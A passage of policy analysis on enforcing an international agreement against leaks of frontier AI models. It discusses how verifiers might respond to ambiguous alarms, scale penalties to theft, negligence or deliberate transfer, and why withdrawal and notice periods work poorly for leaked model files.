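Baker and colleagues list responses a verifier could use while the evidence is still ambiguous: asking for clarification, investigating a particular point, demanding more intrusive checks, requesting a temporary pause of computing clusters, or imposing partial penalties. An alarm with a 40% chance of being false is a good reason to ask questions but a poor reason to impose sanctions. Pausing a cluster would pressure the company or its government, but it would not stop a gang from running its copy of the model elsewhere.

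The penalty should also depend on how the model got out. A state that suffered a theft despite good security and reported it promptly should get help rather than punishment. A negligent state should have to fix its security by a deadline and accept more frequent inspections. If a state tolerated leaks, the other side could suspend its market access, as Daley suggests, or restrict chip exports to it. A deliberate transfer could justify broader sanctions.

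Withdrawal is a weaker threat here than in most arms treaties. If one side secretly builds banned missiles, the other can leave the treaty and build its own. If the United States left this agreement, it would gain nothing from being free to let criminals have its models. It could publish open-weight models without restriction and turn inspectors away, but it would lose its access to Chinese records.

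Treaties usually require a state to give notice before it leaves. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice for an agreement that limits training, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long. That reasoning does not apply to a leaked file. Finke also notes that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate, though North Korea has built nuclear weapons anyway.

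Finke expects the threat of reputational damage to be the main reason great powers comply, unless states can shut down one another's AI systems. That threat is weakest when nobody can tell complicity from theft, because a government that gave a model away can blame a hacker.
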